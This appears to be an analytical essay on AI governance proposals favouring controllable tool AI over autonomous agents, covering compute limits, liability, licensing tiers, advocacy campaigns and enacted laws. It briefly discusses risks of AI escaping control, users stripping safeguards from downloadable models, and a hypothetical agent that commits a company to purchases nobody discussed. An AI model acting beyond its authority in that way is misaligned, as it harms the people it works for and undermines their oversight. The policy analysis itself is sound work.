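Aguirre admits that computation is only a rough measure of ability, and that fixed limits on it would restrict systems less over time. In image recognition, the computation needed for a given level of performance has fallen by a factor of about 2.5 each year. If the same rate held for the most capable systems, after three years developers could achieve with 10²⁷ FLOP what had previously taken nearly 1.6 × 10²⁸.

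### Liability and licences

For systems below the limits, Aguirre proposes a liability rule that could take effect before regulators were ready. A developer whose system was strong in all three properties would face strict liability, meaning that people harmed by the system would not have to prove the developer careless. Liability would also be joint and several, so they could recover their losses from any of the companies responsible. Executives could be personally liable for gross negligence, and the worst cases could lead to criminal charges.

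A developer could escape strict liability by showing that the system was weak, narrow, passive, or guaranteed to be safe, or that it used no more than a tenth of the permitted computation. Ordinary rules about fault would then apply. Aguirre hopes companies would decide that full AGI was not worth the risk to themselves.

Liability works poorly for the largest disasters, since no company can pay more than it owns. If a system caused $10 trillion of damage and its developer was worth $500 billion, the developer could pay at most 5% of it. Aguirre grants that liability is not the right way to prevent risks on this scale, and would add court orders to halt dangerous work and, eventually, tiered licensing.

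| Tier | Kind of system | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Weak in all three properties | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Possibly an approved safety case, depending on use |
| 2 | Strong in two | Registration | An approved safety case and independent audits |
| 3 | Strong in all three | Approval of a safety and security plan | A guarantee that the risk is below a set level, and a shutdown switch nobody can remove |
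| 4 | Above either computation limit | Prohibited | Prohibited |

Aguirre listed GPT-4 as strong only in generality, which puts it in tier 1. The agents on sale by late 2026 would probably belong in tier 3. A law that might have kept such products off the market in early 2025 would now have to require their withdrawal or approve them after release, and Aguirre had warned that systems are very hard to withdraw once they are in use.

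Aguirre expects that AI tools would still displace a great many workers and make scams and personalised manipulation more effective, problems he judges only "probably, in principle" manageable. Medical progress would also be slower than with AGI. The argument for waiting is that almost everyone would still benefit if AGI came only once somebody could build it safely, while a mistake made in haste might be permanent.

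### The Future of Life Institute's campaign

The Future of Life Institute was promoting tool AI before Aguirre's essay. Its president, Max Tegmark, argued in *The Hopium Wars* (2024) against an American strategy of racing China to AGI. He called this a "suicide race" because companies were closer to building AGI than to controlling it, so whoever finished first would lose too. A month later, when a US congressional commission recommended a programme to build AGI modelled on the Manhattan Project, the institute repeated the argument in its newsletter *Tool AI > Uncontrollable AGI*.

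Tegmark defined tool AI as AI "that we can control" and that helps people accomplish specific goals. This includes driverless cars, protein prediction and existing military AI. It would also include an AGI if somebody learned to control it, whereas Aguirre's definition depends on what a system can do. Tegmark's definition is easier to agree with than Aguirre's, but it is harder to apply because a regulator would first have to determine whether a system is controllable.

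The proposed remedy is national safety standards like those for drugs and aircraft, with light rules for low-risk tools. Companies could not sell AGI until they had shown they could control it. For the most dangerous kinds, the standards would also apply to development. Tegmark wants numerical guarantees and gives the example of jet engines, which must fail less than once in a million hours. But 1,000 AI systems running all year at that limit would fail about nine times in total. That might be acceptable for a tool whose failures are small, but not for a system that could escape control.

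The Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) turned the position into a list of principles, drawn up at a meeting in New Orleans in January. It calls for "trustworthy and controllable AI tools" and for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and scientific consensus that it is safe. It would also require independent review before anyone develops highly autonomous systems "where controllability is not obvious". Yoshua Bengio, Steve Bannon, Susan Rice and Mustafa Suleyman signed it, along with 904 other people and 313 organisations.

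The institute promoted similar ideas with an advertising campaign of up to $8 million in five American states. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Statement of shared principles on AI* (2026), 83% of Americans polled agreed that humanity must remain in control of AI. This is weak evidence of support for restricting agents, since someone who wants an agent to book flights and answer email could also agree. In May, the institute's podcast presented a newer series of essays by Aguirre in *Why We Should Build AI Tools, Not AI Replacements (with Anthony Aguirre)*, which covered purpose-built tools, limits on access, and liability.

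Neither the declaration nor the main text of Tegmark's essay mentions Drexler or CAIS. Both share Drexler's claim that people can have most of the benefits of advanced AI without a general agent, but Karnofsky had made a similar claim in 2012, and it is common enough that the resemblance is only weak evidence of Drexler's influence.

Tegmark and Aguirre also commend *A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan. As Aguirre describes it, a single international body would carry out all frontier AI development, with outright prohibitions instead of graduated rules. He endorses the plan but thinks it would take even more political will than the limits in *Keep the Future Human*. Neither connects it with Drexler, and a single developer for the most advanced AI is very different from the competing services he hoped would check one another.

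### A scenario of tools

The Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded in the 1980s to promote nanotechnology, took a less prescriptive approach in 2025. Its *AI Pathways*, by Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers, describes two possible futures. One is built on tool AI, which is advanced, controllable and often narrow, and is meant to speed up progress "without replacing human judgment". The other relies on decentralised and defensive technologies. The institute's *Two new AI futures mapped out* presents both as plausible worlds of 2035 for readers to criticise, not as predictions or endorsements.

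The project's announcements do not mention Drexler, but the project has several personal links to him. Aguirre and Owen Cotton-Barratt, Drexler's former colleague, both contributed to the tool scenario. Erkers also hosted a conversation with the podcaster Nathan Labenz, *My Positive Vision for the AI Future, from the Existential Hope Podcast*, which has a chapter called "Comprehensive AI Services". Erkers therefore knew of the model, but that does not show that the scenario came from it.

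Nearly every expert interviewed for the project preferred a tool AI future, at least in the near term. A commenter on the EA Forum launch post found this surprising, because banning AI agents had little support in surveys the commenter had run, receiving one vote out of 39 on the EA Forum. The commenter noted that the survey question implied a permanent ban. One of the project's team replied that people mostly saw tool AI as an interim solution, which would give society time to prepare and leave AGI possible later. Drexler, by contrast, doubted that anyone would have a compelling reason to build AGI agents at all.

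### Writing the distinction into law

A law that favours tools has to define "tool". Some commenters on Tegmark's essay thought that even controllable assistants could be too dangerous if they would do anything for anyone, and someone conceded in reply that reasonable standards would presumably ban fully unrestricted ones. Under such standards, user control would not be enough to make a system an acceptable tool. Another reader proposed that a tool should answer from the data it already has and then shut down. This definition is clear, but it excludes any program that looks something up on the web.

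Aguirre's tiers replace the single line with three scales, which helps with systems such as driverless cars, but someone must still decide where "strong" begins on each scale. The scales also miss some dangers from narrow systems, and Aguirre suggests that an expert virology system should be in a higher tier even if it is passive.

*Acting with AI* (2026), a paper on American tort law, the law of compensation for harm, classifies what people do with AI rather than the machines themselves. It distinguishes pure tool use, collaborative planning between a person and an AI, and "autonomous drift". For example, a company might use a model to translate a supplier's contract, then work out a negotiating plan with it, and later find that the model has committed the company to purchases nobody discussed. If the translation were wrong, the ordinary rules on defective products and inadequate warnings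 would apply. For the shared plan, the paper draws on the test courts use for independent contractors, which is based on how much control the client had.

This fits Drexler's definition of a service, which also depends on the job. But a court can study an interaction only after it has happened, while a regulator deciding whether to license a training run has to judge the model before anyone has used it.

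### Adding the missing part

Any such rule has to allow for users who turn tools into agents, as hobbyists did with GPT-4 in 2023. Aguirre acknowledges in a footnote that it may be hard to create a very general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous. Suggested remedies include training models to plan poorly and building oracles that avoid questions about what to do.

The proposed rules are meant to account for such changes. A system counts as strong in autonomy if people can "easily" make it so, and as passive only if it would stay passive after modest modification. Aguirre would have regulators assume that users will remove whatever safeguards they can from models that anyone can download, and he would restrict the release of such models when they are powerful.

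These tests close the loophole, but they also mean the exemption for passive systems covers few of the general models people most want to use. If a capable general model needs only a simple loop to become an agent, it belongs in the same tier as an agent, however its developer markets it. The exemption then covers mostly narrow or weak AI, plus any strong general system whose limits somebody can guarantee. The same tests would apply to Bengio's Scientist AI.

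### Rivals who build agents

Gwern's argument that customers prefer agents applies to countries as well as companies. Tegmark replies that governments do not need to trust each other, because each would regulate AGI out of self-interest. He says the United States and China could then press other countries to do the same.

Whether self-interest is enough to stop a government from racing depends on how likely it thinks the winner is to stay in control. Suppose it values winning and keeping control at 100, mutual restraint at 60, and either a rival's victory or a machine takeover at 0, and let q be the chance that the winner keeps control. If its rival holds back, racing is worth 100q, so the government should also hold back whenever q is below 60%. If the rival races and the two are evenly matched, racing is worth 50q and holding back is worth nothing, so the government would race even if it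 put q at only 10%. A government will therefore hold back from self-interest alone only if it believes control is practically impossible. Otherwise, each government needs some assurance that the other will hold back, which Aguirre's monitored chips are meant to provide.

Readers of *The Hopium Wars* raised both parts of this problem. One objected that the solution was an agreement rather than a refusal to race, and that treaties on nuclear weapons and climate had not gone well. Another thought the main dispute was whether losing control of AI was worse or more likely than nearly permanent authoritarian rule. Someone who fears dictatorship more than an AI takeover would not value those outcomes equally and would have a stronger reason to race.

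### What the law distinguished by late 2026

Some enacted laws take autonomy into account, but they do not separate tools from agents as Aguirre proposed. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, defines an AI system as one with "varying levels of autonomy", which covers both tools and agents. It puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk", and presumes this risk for models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Regulators may also consider a model's autonomy and the tools it can use when deciding whether it belongs in this category. Once it does, its developer has the same duties whether the model mostly answers questions or mostly acts.

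Aguirre had two main complaints about the Act. Its reach is limited, because it exempts military AI and is hard to enforce against American companies. It also regulates the use of general-purpose AI in Europe without treating AGI as an unacceptable risk or preventing anyone from developing it.

California's law on frontier AI, signed in September 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, including serious crimes committed by a model without meaningful human oversight and a model's escape from its developer's control. Developers must therefore assess autonomy, but the law neither requires a separate licence for autonomous systems nor exempts tools.

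American courts had yet to settle how negligence law applies when an autonomous agent injures somebody. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, first published in the *Journal of Tort Law*, predicts that developers will say they could not have foreseen the exact chain of events, and argues that this should not excuse them. Some scholars see little need for a special legal category for autonomous agents. One of them, Herbosch, argues that existing liability law needs only targeted changes, such as treating flawed training data as a manufacturing defect, according to *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of recent work in The Regulatory Review. That change would apply to translation software as well as to autonomous agents.
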